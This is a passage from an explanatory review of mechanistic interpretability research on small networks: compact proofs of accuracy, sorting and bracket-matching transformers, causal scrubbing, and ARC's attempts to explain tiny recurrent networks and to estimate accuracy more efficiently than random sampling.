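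One proof for this network multiplies some of the attention matrices together, which keeps the bound on the error below 8, and guarantees an accuracy of 63.5%. If the proof instead handles the matrices one at a time, the bound is 97 and the guarantee falls to 29.3%. Both proofs cover the same network and rely on the same account of its algorithm, but the looser one has to allow for attention errors that never occur.

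The error is not completely structureless. Gross and colleagues filled the four remainders with random numbers of the same typical size and multiplied them. The largest difference was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, which is too far to be chance. The errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest that this pattern survives training because a large maximum tends to be farther above the other numbers, so a little noise in the attention is less likely to change the answer. Still, random numbers reproduce about 70% of the error, which suggests that most of it has no pattern.

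### Poor understanding or lossy compression?

Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses the trend found within each group. Among proofs of the same kind, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. For example, some proofs replace the attention table with its strongest pattern, and their bounds are tighter for networks in which that pattern is more dominant. In one family of these proofs, the pattern's dominance accounts for 41% of the variance in bound tightness. The overall trend reverses because the proofs that use more understanding are also much shorter, and shorter proofs have looser bounds.

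Gross and colleagues suggest two possible reasons the bounds are loose. The first is that any short description of a network loses something unless the network is perfectly compressible. If this is right, shorter proofs would give weaker guarantees no matter how well someone understood the network. The second is that the understanding is incomplete, in which case better interpretability should tighten the bounds.

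The two readings seem to fit different parts of the network. The copying table seems to reflect a gap in understanding, since nobody has explained how the network fits 64 numbers into 32 dimensions, and an explanation might greatly reduce the computation needed to check the table. The attention error looks more like lossy compression. Gross and colleagues already know the main pattern there, and most of the remainder behaves like noise. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, understanding the algorithm better would not help, because the difficulty is in showing that the remainder is harmless.

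### ARC's case against proof

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from it that provable guarantees are not a workable long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

ARC also argues that the absence of a pattern is usually very hard to prove. Its examples include cryptographic hash functions, whose outputs appear random although nobody can prove that they have no hidden structure. It adds that interpretability researchers don't require such proofs of themselves. In an image-processing network, for example, they may find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one and conclude that the first helps activate the second. A proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, but in practice researchers assume that there is no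 such neuron until someone finds one.

ARC wants to make this kind of assumption systematic with its mechanistic estimates. For the random matrices above, if we knew only the typical size of the entries in the four remainders and treated the entries as random, we would expect an error of about 1.31. This is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the bound of 97 is, but it is too low, so a proof that relied on it would be wrong.

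Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, produced a mechanistic estimate of the same Max-of-K network's accuracy. His method roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC describes the results as "much closer to the true accuracy" than the proofs' guarantees, but its summary gives no figures.

That result is encouraging, but the test is weak. A lower bound is supposed to be below the true value, so an estimate has an advantage when the two are compared on how close they come to it. The networks are also right 99.92% of the time on average, so guessing 100% without looking at their weights would be off by only 0.08 percentage points on average. A more informative test would be whether the method can tell a network that is 99.9% accurate from one that is 99% accurate, or predict which sequences each gets wrong.

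The estimate also doesn't obviously make the explanation shorter. If it follows the cubic proof closely, it probably uses a similar number of table entries from the network, and the improvement is that one can infer a higher accuracy from them. No longer assuming the worst case removes the penalty for structureless error, but the copying table still has 4,096 entries that nobody has explained.

A proof holds for any weights, even weights chosen to mislead. A mechanistic estimate can fail if training or a person has made small errors line up on a few inputs. ARC expects to have to search for explanations during training, so that they can take account of how the weights came about, including any deliberately hidden behaviour.

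## How complete and how short are the explanations of networks that sort lists or match brackets?

Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to sort numbers and found that networks with the same architecture and perfect accuracy could use either of two algorithms. They report neither parameter counts nor the length of any explanation, so their results can't be compared directly with those for the Max-of-K network. But the results show how much a correct one-line statement of an algorithm can leave out.

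In most of the experiments, a network reads 16 different whole numbers in random order, then a separator token, and outputs the numbers from smallest to largest. Each layer has one attention head and an MLP, and the tokens carry no position information. With vectors of 64 numbers, the attention matrices alone hold 2 × 4 × 64 × 64 = 32,768 weights.

### Sorting a list of three numbers

Sorting can be done by repeating a single step, which is to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last output. One attention head is enough for this. Take the list 8, 3, 5 and an invented head that ignores any number no larger than the last output. Among the larger numbers, each step up in size cuts the attention to a third. The head copies whatever it attends to:

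1. At the separator, there is no previous output, so all three numbers compete. The 3 gets about 90% of the attention, the 5 gets about 10%, and the 8 gets almost none. The network outputs 3.
2. At the 3, the 5 is two steps up and the 8 is five steps up. The 5 therefore gets 27 times as much attention as the 8, or about 96% of the total, and the network outputs 5.
3. At the 5, only the 8 is larger, so it gets all the attention.

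Numbers that are close in value make the task harder, but this head still works. Even if the list contained every number above 3, the 4 would get two-thirds of the attention. The ideal mechanism therefore works on lists of any length.

### Two ways to sort

Gatmiry and colleagues told their networks apart by deleting the second attention layer. Some remained perfectly accurate, and the rest sorted almost no lists correctly. Deleting the first attention layer made every network fail.

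Single-stage networks don't need the second attention layer. They resemble the invented head, but their attention is less focused. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention. Such a network can still give the right answer when most of its attention is on the wrong number, so Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the head selects a few candidates and the later parts of the network choose among them. They do not show how the MLPs make this choice.

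Two-stage networks need both attention layers, but each layer's role depends on the gap between the last output and the next one. In many of these networks, the first layer is enough when the gap is 1, and the second layer becomes more important as the gap grows. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced each layer in turn to attend to a number they chose. At a gap of 20, redirecting the second layer almost always changed the answer, while redirecting the first layer's direct contribution to the output almost never did.

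At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to narrow the second layer's search. If the last output was 250 and the first layer attends to 270, the second layer usually attends most to a number between the two. At typical gaps, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

### Why do single-stage networks fail on longer lists?

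When a list contains K different numbers chosen at random from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers, about 2 for 128 and exactly 1 for 256. A network trained on short lists therefore gets few examples of the small gaps that are common in long ones.

Single-stage networks make mistakes on runs of consecutive numbers, even in short lists. Among networks trained on lists of 32 numbers, the single-stage ones got 89% of the outputs right on lists made up entirely of consecutive numbers, while the two-stage ones got 100%. The chance of drawing such a list at random is about 10⁻³⁹, so an ordinary accuracy test would never include one.

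The rule "output the smallest number larger than the last one" describes both kinds of network on lists of the training length. It implies that both should also sort longer lists, but the single-stage networks fail to do so. The difference depends on how reliably the attention scores separate neighbouring numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues found that the scores in the first layer of a two-stage network fluctuate from one number to the next instead of falling smoothly. If single-stage networks have similar fluctuations, their failures come from details of the weights that the rule leaves out.

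The failure is also specific to networks with one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage networks sorted long lists too. The pattern reversed for networks that only had to find the smallest number in a list: single-stage networks did better on long lists. So a simpler algorithm doesn't reliably indicate how a network will behave outside its training data.

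Small differences in a network's starting weights can change which algorithm it learns. In one set of 100 networks, 26% became two-stage. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero.

The explanation is incomplete even for two-stage networks. In 12 of the 17 that Gatmiry and colleagues examined, the first MLP affected the output mainly through later layers, and deleting its direct contribution seldom changed an answer. In the other five, the same deletion changed more than half of the outputs. They also trained four-layer networks but found no clean division of work by gap size in them, and did not try to explain the ones that used three or four layers.

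### How two heads divide the numbers

A smaller sorting network has no MLP, so there are fewer places for unexplained computation. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Its vocabulary has 52 tokens, including the separator, and it represents each token as a vector of 96 numbers. The embedding and unembedding each have 52 × 96 = 4,992 weights, and the two heads together have 2 × 4 × 96 × 48 = 36,864. The total is 46,848 weights, excluding any biases, position embeddings and normalisation parameters.

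Multiplying the matrices gives an attention table and a copying table for each head, as with the Max-of-K network. As in the invented example, each head generally attends most strongly to numbers just above the current one, and it copies the number it attends to.

The four tables have 4 × 52 × 52 = 10,816 entries, about a quarter of the number of weights. This is the amount of material to interpret, not the length of an explanation. Urdshals and Urdshals don't measure how few numbers would be enough to describe the tables or guarantee the network's accuracy.

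They do show that the algorithm statement leaves out how the heads share the work. Early in training, both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, each head copies its own ranges, which they call vocabulary-splitting. When they trained the network on lists whose numbers were closer together, the heads first split the numbers this way, but later one head copied all the numbers and the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to, which they call copy-suppression. Replacing the second head's output with its average left the accuracy unchanged but slightly raised the loss, so the head seems to make small adjustments to the network's confidence.

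The training data strongly influences which arrangement appears. When lists had similar average gaps, the network trained on the least varied gaps almost switched off one head, more varied gaps led to copy-suppression, and the most varied gaps led to vocabulary-splitting.

The study's closest measure to explanation length is the local learning coefficient, which measures the network's complexity. It is based on how quickly the range of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A lower value means that more changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. The coefficient falls when the heads split up the numbers, which suggests that this arrangement is simpler than the overlapping one. But only the order of the values at different stages of training is considered trustworthy, so the values can't be converted into the length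 of an explanation.

The algorithm also fits poorly in some rare cases. About 99% of the predictions in the training data fall in parts of the attention tables where the network behaves as expected, with an average loss between 0.02 and 0.04. The remaining 1% involve unusually large gaps, and their loss is between 0.30 and 0.62. In one of the parts that cover these cases, attention tends to rise as the numbers get larger, when it should fall. Urdshals and Urdshals call their interpretation approximate and say there is "probably more going on in the model".

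### Testing an explanation of a bracket checker

Neither sorting study gives a single score for how much of the network's performance the whole explanation accounts for. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to calculate such a score and applied it to a transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. For example, `(())` is balanced, but `)(` is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each and reads up to 40 brackets. Redwood gave no parameter count and did not measure the length of its explanation.

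The explanation starts from a familiar algorithm. Reading from right to left, a string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- Count test: the whole string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Depth test: no ending of the string, however short, has more opening brackets than closing ones.

According to the researchers, the network works with proportions instead of counts. In `(())`, the share of opening brackets is 0 in the last bracket, 0 in the last two, a third in the last three, and a half overall. The string passes the depth test because the share never exceeds a half, and it passes the count test because the overall share is exactly a half. The string `)(` also passes the count test, but it fails the depth test because its last bracket is an opening one.

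They traced these steps to parts of the network. One head in the first layer calculates the proportions by spreading its attention over the current bracket and those after it. The MLPs turn the proportions into yes-or-no results. One head in the second layer and one in the third then pass on the result of the count test. The other head in the third layer checks the depth test at every position.

Causal scrubbing tests such claims by randomising the parts that should be unimportant, and swapping the activations that should be interchangeable, if the explanation is right. Suppose the network is checking (()) and, according to the explanation, a head passes on only the result of the count test. The researchers can then replace the head's output with its output for any other string that passes this test, such as ))((. If the explanation is correct, the network should still perform well.

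The replacement in this example does harm because the two heads that output the result of the count test also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. This check isn't part of the usual algorithm and isn't needed, since any string that starts with a closing bracket fails at least one of the other tests. Adding the check to the explanation rules out ))(( as a replacement.

The researchers scored each version of the explanation on a scale from 0%, the loss when they shuffled the network's outputs at random, to 100%, the loss of the intact network:

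| What the explanation claims | Loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads report the count test and one reports the depth test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
| The count heads get their information from the first layer's head | 0.55 | 88% |
| That head encodes the proportion along one particular direction | 0.53 | 88% |
| The depth head combines separate results from each position | 0.97 | 77% |
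| The same, with proportions adjusted to the actual attention | 0.68 | 84% |
| Separate results, each from three named components replaced independently | 0.69 | 84% |
| Separate results, each from the same three components replaced together | 0.81 | 81% |
| The detailed accounts of the count heads and the depth head, combined | 1.22 | 72% |

The score generally falls as the explanation becomes more specific. The claim that two heads output the result of the count test doesn't specify how they get it, so it allows fewer replacements than a claim about where their information comes from. Each added claim could be wrong, and combining the two detailed accounts roughly adds their losses together.

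Describing the weights more exactly recovered some of the lost performance. The first layer's head puts some attention on earlier brackets too, and correcting for this raised the score from 77% to 84%. The correction uses a separate number for each combination of position and string length, so the more faithful explanation is longer.

### What does 72% mean?

The 72% figure doesn't mean that the explanation accounts for 72% of what the network does. Only 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that always reported a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. All five versions that split up the depth head's input by position have a higher loss than that. If the scale started from this constant guess, the best version overall would recover about 48%, and the combined version would score below zero.

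The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included this comparison. They still consider the combined result meaningful because the network is very confident, so each wrong answer caused by the replacements greatly increases the loss. The network's 82% accuracy with the replacements is also higher than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". This suggests that the explanation captures some of the computation, but it is far from complete.

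A high score can also be misleading. The first version recovered 88% even though it missed the check on the first bracket, because the count test usually agrees with the more accurate description. Replacements can also help on some inputs and hurt on others, so the average looks good. The two versions with three named components scored higher than the less specific version they were based on. The researchers think this increase was unjustified, because replacing activations independently had diluted signals that contradicted the explanation.

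They tested only randomly generated strings, on which the intact network is 99.99% accurate, and not the harder strings on which it makes more errors. They also did not explain how individual neurons turn the proportions into test results, and they left out at least one other head that seemed to detect some unbalanced strings.

### Many solutions for nested brackets

Even a good explanation of one bracket network may not apply to another. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained transformers to predict the next bracket in strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. After [(, for example, the only closing bracket allowed was a round one. The networks had two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 50 numbers. Wen and colleagues report no parameter count or explanation length.

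In networks that were at least 97% accurate, the second layer usually didn't attend to the last unmatched opening bracket. One might expect it to, because the textbook algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open with the most recent on top.

Wen and colleagues compared networks trained from 40 random starts by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. The average difference was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received position information, compared with 2.85 for random attention. Good performance therefore did little to determine the attention pattern. The average fell to 0.24 when they restricted the first layer's output to each bracket's type and depth, so the unrestricted architecture accounts for some of the variation.

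They also proved what an ideal network with this restricted first layer has to do. Apart from some technical conditions, it can predict correctly at any length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out:

contribution of the opening bracket + contribution of its closing partner = 0

After [(), the two round brackets cancel and the square one remains, so the next closing bracket has to be square. If several brackets remain open, their depths show which one comes first. The head doesn't need to single out a bracket for this. Uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight, is enough, and networks that used it were more than 99% accurate even though their attention patterns contain no trace of the nesting.

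A second theorem shows that, with high probability, a large enough random transformer will closely approximate any chosen smaller transformer once the right weights are deleted. Two networks made this way can perform different tasks and still have any one weight matrix in common, so inspecting that matrix can't reveal which task a network performs. This shows that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

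These results refute the idea that one can reliably read a network's algorithm from a single attention pattern or weight matrix, but, as Wen and colleagues say, they don't contradict research that traces a computation through the whole network. Redwood's explanation is of this kind, because it describes how several heads and MLPs work together and tests them by intervention. It covers only one trained network, though, and the same algorithm might be arranged differently in another.

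The results also leave open the possibility of short explanations. The cancellation rule fits on a single line and applies to ideal networks with very different attention patterns. But trained networks follow it only approximately. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, they were far from perfect, and those that broke the rule more tended to do worse. Predicting how a particular network will do on long strings therefore requires measuring how far its weights depart from the rule.

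## Why do some networks with a few hundred parameters still lack a full explanation?

ARC's work on AlgZoo, a collection of networks it published in January 2026, suggests that a network with a few hundred parameters can be hard to explain, even though most of the networks described so far have thousands. AlgZoo's networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and fall into four families that perform different tasks. The largest one that ARC "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

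### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the right answer is the first position. A network with d hidden neurons keeps a hidden state h of d numbers, which starts at zero. When it reads the next number, xₜ, it updates the hidden state as follows:

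hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

After the last of the n numbers, it calculates a logit for each position:

logits = C hₙ

The matrix A has d × d weights, b has d, and C has n × d, so the network has d × (d + n + 1) parameters. ARC studied three of these networks and also built an improved version of each by hand. It measures accuracy on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

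| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | full | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | partial | 99% |

### Ten parameters and six regions

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. In the hand-built version, the first number, x₀, activates one neuron if it is positive and the other if it is negative. After the second number, x₁, the two neurons hold these values:

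- first neuron = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)
- second neuron = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first neuron raises the logit for the first position and lowers the logit for the second, and the second neuron does the opposite. For the sequence 3, 5, the neurons' values are 2 and 0, the logits are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. ARC first rescales each neuron so that the weights in b are exactly 1 and −1. This doesn't change the outputs, because smaller weights out of a neuron can offset a larger weight into it.

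Next, ARC divides the plane of possible inputs into regions. The sign of x₀ determines which neuron is active after the first step. The second number then leaves the first neuron active, the second neuron active, or both. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 regions, each a wedge with its tip at the origin. Within a wedge, no neuron switches on or off, so the second logit minus the first is a linear formula:

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive

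The result should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end and every input is on the same side of the line x₀ = x₁, so ARC only needs to know which coefficient is larger. In one of them, for example, x₁ is larger than x₀, both are positive, and a₁ is larger than a₀. The formula therefore gives a negative result throughout the wedge, and the network is always correct there.

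The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two wedges, where both neurons are active. The network can be right everywhere in these wedges only if a₀ and a₁ are equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. This difference tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge, or 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Inputs from this normal distribution are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the total angle divided by a full turn of 2π radians, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

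The calculation takes a handful of operations, while getting an equally precise answer without it would require running the network on tens of thousands of random inputs.

### Forty bits or 320?

ARC scores this explanation with surprise accounting. The calculation is almost exact, so nearly all the surprise comes from the checks it relies on:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size
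- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four simpler wedges
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each

The total is about 40 bits, though the 4 bits in the middle seem unnecessary. If only one neuron is active at the end, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ equals the size of one weight in A, which the first step has already compared with 1. Leaving out those 4 bits would reduce the total only slightly, to 36.

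Ten 32-bit weights take up 320 bits, eight times as many as the explanation. This ratio depends on the storage format, and would be four at 16 bits per weight. The count also treats every stored bit as a choice that training could have made, although the rescaling shows that two of the ten numbers make no difference to the outputs. The 320 bits are therefore only an upper limit on how much optimisation went into the network. ARC thinks the actual amount is plausibly about 40 bits, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges almost equal, which accounts for 22 of those bits.

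The explanation's 40 bits account only for how often the network is right. Nobody could reconstruct the weights, or even the logits, from them, so the explanation does not compress the network to an eighth of its size.

### How regions multiply

Checking one region at a time stops working for longer sequences. If the earlier numbers are fixed, each neuron switches on or off at one value of the next number, so two neurons can divide that number's possible values into at most three intervals, and 16 neurons into at most 17. The first number gives only two cases because every neuron switches at zero.

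Suppose each later number splits every existing region into as many parts as there are intervals. The 32-parameter network, with four neurons and three numbers, would have 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 regions. The 432-parameter network would have 2 × 17⁹, or about 240 billion. This is only an illustration, since the trained network may have far fewer regions, but the count grows exponentially with the number of steps.

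The number of weights grows much more slowly than the number of regions, because the network uses the same A and b at every step. At 32 bits each, 432 weights take 13,824 bits. Even with only one bit per region, an explanation of the illustrative network would become longer than the list of weights at the fifth number, when there are 167,042 regions. Checking all the regions would also take far more computation than running the network on a reasonable number of random inputs.

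ARC already considers the 32-parameter network too deep for a purely case-by-case explanation, so it uses approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Changing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of its two neurons and reverses its logits, so checking three of the wedges also covers the other three. In a trained network, such symmetries hold only approximately, so treating them as exact saves work but adds some error.

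ARC estimated the 32-parameter network's accuracy in two ways, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as random sampling, but ARC is less certain that they amount to a full understanding.

### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role. It found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that receive almost nothing from the other neurons. Their updates are approximately:

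- neuron 2 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4)
- neuron 4 = ReLU(next number − old neuron 2 − old neuron 4)

The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number so far has been negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

Three more neurons build on this pair:

- neuron 7 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − next number)
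- neuron 6 = ReLU(old neuron 2 − next number)
- neuron 1 = ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 + old neuron 6 − old neuron 7 − next number)

Since ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, each of these holds a maximum minus the latest number. For neuron 7, it is the maximum of the whole sequence so far. Neuron 6 leaves out the number before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. ARC calls the last two leave-one-out maximums. With idealised weights, the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2 gives these values:

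| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the latest number, 2, back to the last row gives a maximum of 3 + 2 = 5. Leaving out the 5 gives 1 + 2 = 3, while leaving out the 1 still gives 5. A leave-one-out maximum differs from the overall maximum only if it leaves out the largest number, and it is then the second-largest, which makes it useful for the task.

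These formulas describe the weights into five of the 16 neurons. Each neuron has one weight from the input and 16 from the hidden state, so the formulas cover 85 of the 432 parameters. These 85 weights have values close to −1, 0 or 1.

### The hand-built version is larger

ARC extended the pattern into a hand-built network that calculates all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. It needs 22 hidden neurons, so by the earlier formula it has 22 × (22 + 10 + 1) = 726 parameters, 68% more than the trained network.

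Some of the network's errors may come from the zero in the running maximum, which hides differences between negative numbers. The second-largest number is negative in about 1.1% of sequences of ten.

Although larger, this network is easier to describe because it repeats one idea for each position. The trained network has only 16 neurons, too few for this design. It presumably uses some neurons for several jobs, which would save parameters but make each neuron harder to describe.

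ARC gives three reasons why its explanation of the trained network goes no further:

1. Most of the other 11 neurons have many substantial connections, so they don't separate into small groups like the five above.
2. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, so the second may work differently from the first.
3. The formulas for the five neurons are approximations, and their errors become more important for neurons that depend on several others.

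The first two are gaps in the algorithm and in its mapping to the network. The third is the same problem of small deviations that loosened the proofs for the Max-of-K transformers. ARC says it has some understanding of the network but hasn't turned that understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC has set an open challenge to find a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy that is at least as good as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation.

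It is hard to estimate the network's accuracy more efficiently than by random sampling. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications. The measured accuracy is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value after 1,000 runs, and within 0.2 after 10,000. To match 1,000 runs, a method that analyses the weights would have to get within about 0.7 points using no more than about 2.9 million multiplications.

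A single good estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many such networks. Training new networks from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute. Either test would rule out a method that guesses a high accuracy every time.

The challenge is one case of a broader conjecture that ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose we want a network's average output and can afford N random runs. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimation method, and every setting of its weights has an explanation, that together meet three conditions for any N:

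- The method takes no longer than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
- Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling.
- It is mechanistic.

As stated so far, the principle allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC rules this out by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and reveals nothing else about its structure. If the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method can adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects them with the rest.

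The argument for the principle is that if a surprising average has a structural cause, the explanation can describe it, and otherwise the method can use its computing time to check the cases that matter. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits may depend on only ten of them and happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation only needs to identify the ten bits, because the method can then check the combinations directly. This makes the principle plausible, but it remains a conjecture.

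The principle also doesn't promise a short explanation. It allows one as long as the list of parameters, or longer by a constant factor.

### Attempts by readers

Two readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network in the comments on ARC's post. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, whose inputs are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. This formula explains 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce it and had not examined ten of the other neurons.

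Martin Keane looked at the whole network and found that deleting almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy, so none seem to be spare. He also found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the angle along the spiral indicates a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as strong, helps distinguish the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest.

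ARC asked whether Keane could turn the patterns he had observed into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing them from the weights. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step when only the two largest numbers are present. This let him combine the later steps into a single matrix, but he needed a different matrix for each pair of positions, and a sequence of ten has 90 such pairs if their order matters.

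Keane's simplification also removes the errors that the estimate must account for. When he set all but the two largest numbers to zero, the network became 100% accurate, so its 4.7% error rate on ordinary sequences must come from the other eight numbers, which his analysis leaves out. Both readers found real structure, but neither reported an accuracy estimate derived from the weights.

### Larger random networks are easier

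ARC's other work shows that a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average outputs of MLPs with random, untrained weights. One design had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the network that ARC could not explain.

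Their method calculates how each layer changes the mean, variance and correlations of the known input distribution, without running any inputs through the network. Versions that use more compute also track correlations among three or four neurons at a time. For the networks with four hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

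The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. It was about 1,000-fold for two hidden layers and between 10-fold and 100-fold for four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

This method works because the weights are random and the layers are wide, which keeps the errors from ignoring more complicated correlations small. The 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons, and its weights are trained. Wu and colleagues list both narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. The 432-parameter network also uses the same weights at every step, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs for that reason.

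Wu and colleagues suggest, as future work, separating a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. An explanation would describe the structured part, and a method like theirs would handle the random part.

ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". It plans to perfect its methods on random networks first and then adapt them to each step of training. Through the contest, ARC is inviting others to help with the first stage, using any method, including sampling.

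The first phase of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. One entrant, jamesrahenry, described the published entries in August 2026, before the organisers had announced the final scores, and reported that purely analytic methods lost to carefully designed sampling. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard analytic method would have come about fifth. jamesrahenry's account is personal, and many competitors kept their methods secret. The second phase uses wider, shallower networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and entries close on 17 October 2026 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

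### Is the standard too strict?

Most researchers are satisfied with an explanation that describes a network's algorithm and how the weights implement it. They don't require the explanation to predict the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. One could therefore object that the 432-parameter network seems mysterious mainly because ARC has set an unusually high standard.

The objection has some merit for the 32-parameter network, because whether it counts as fully explained depends on how ARC counts bits. But the explanation of the 432-parameter network is incomplete even by the looser standard, because nobody has yet published an algorithm for it that covers all 16 neurons.

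ARC's standard also covers the network's failures. An explanation has to include the causes of these failures to predict the 4.7% error rate and how it changes when someone alters the weights.

Accuracy is easy to measure in a network this small, but ARC is interested in events too rare to find by sampling, such as a harmful output from a much larger system. If such an output occurred only when three independent conditions were met, each with a probability of one in a million, it would take around 10¹⁸ runs to observe it by sampling. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them. A partial explanation that omitted one condition could be wrong by a factor of a million. ARC treats matching sampling as an intermediate goal because anyone can check it.

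In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, describes the assumptions behind its work. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, for instance by training a network. He considers this less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The 432-parameter network is a small test of the second assumption. Training found its weights automatically, but several people working by hand have not yet found an adequate explanation. ARC hopes an automated search could do better, but has not yet demonstrated one on this network.

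## Are the explanations short because the networks were larger than their tasks required?

Making a network bigger can make its explanation look shorter by comparison. For example, the transformer that adds modulo 113 has 226,816 parameters and a ten-number formula for its logits. Duplicating each of the 512 neurons in its MLP and halving the output weights of both copies would produce a network with exactly the same logits but 358,400 parameters. The ratio of formula to parameters would fall from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 36,000, even though the formula is the same.

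Spare capacity distorts the ratio most for statements of the algorithm, which are also the shortest explanations relative to their networks. The formula stays at ten numbers however wide the network is. Yip and colleagues' account of the MLP needs about three numbers for every neuron, so if training produced a network twice as wide that used the same method, the account would be nearly twice as long and the ratio would hardly change.

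### Two explanations at one size

A network is said to grok when it first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. The explanation of such a network changes during training, although its parameter count stays the same.

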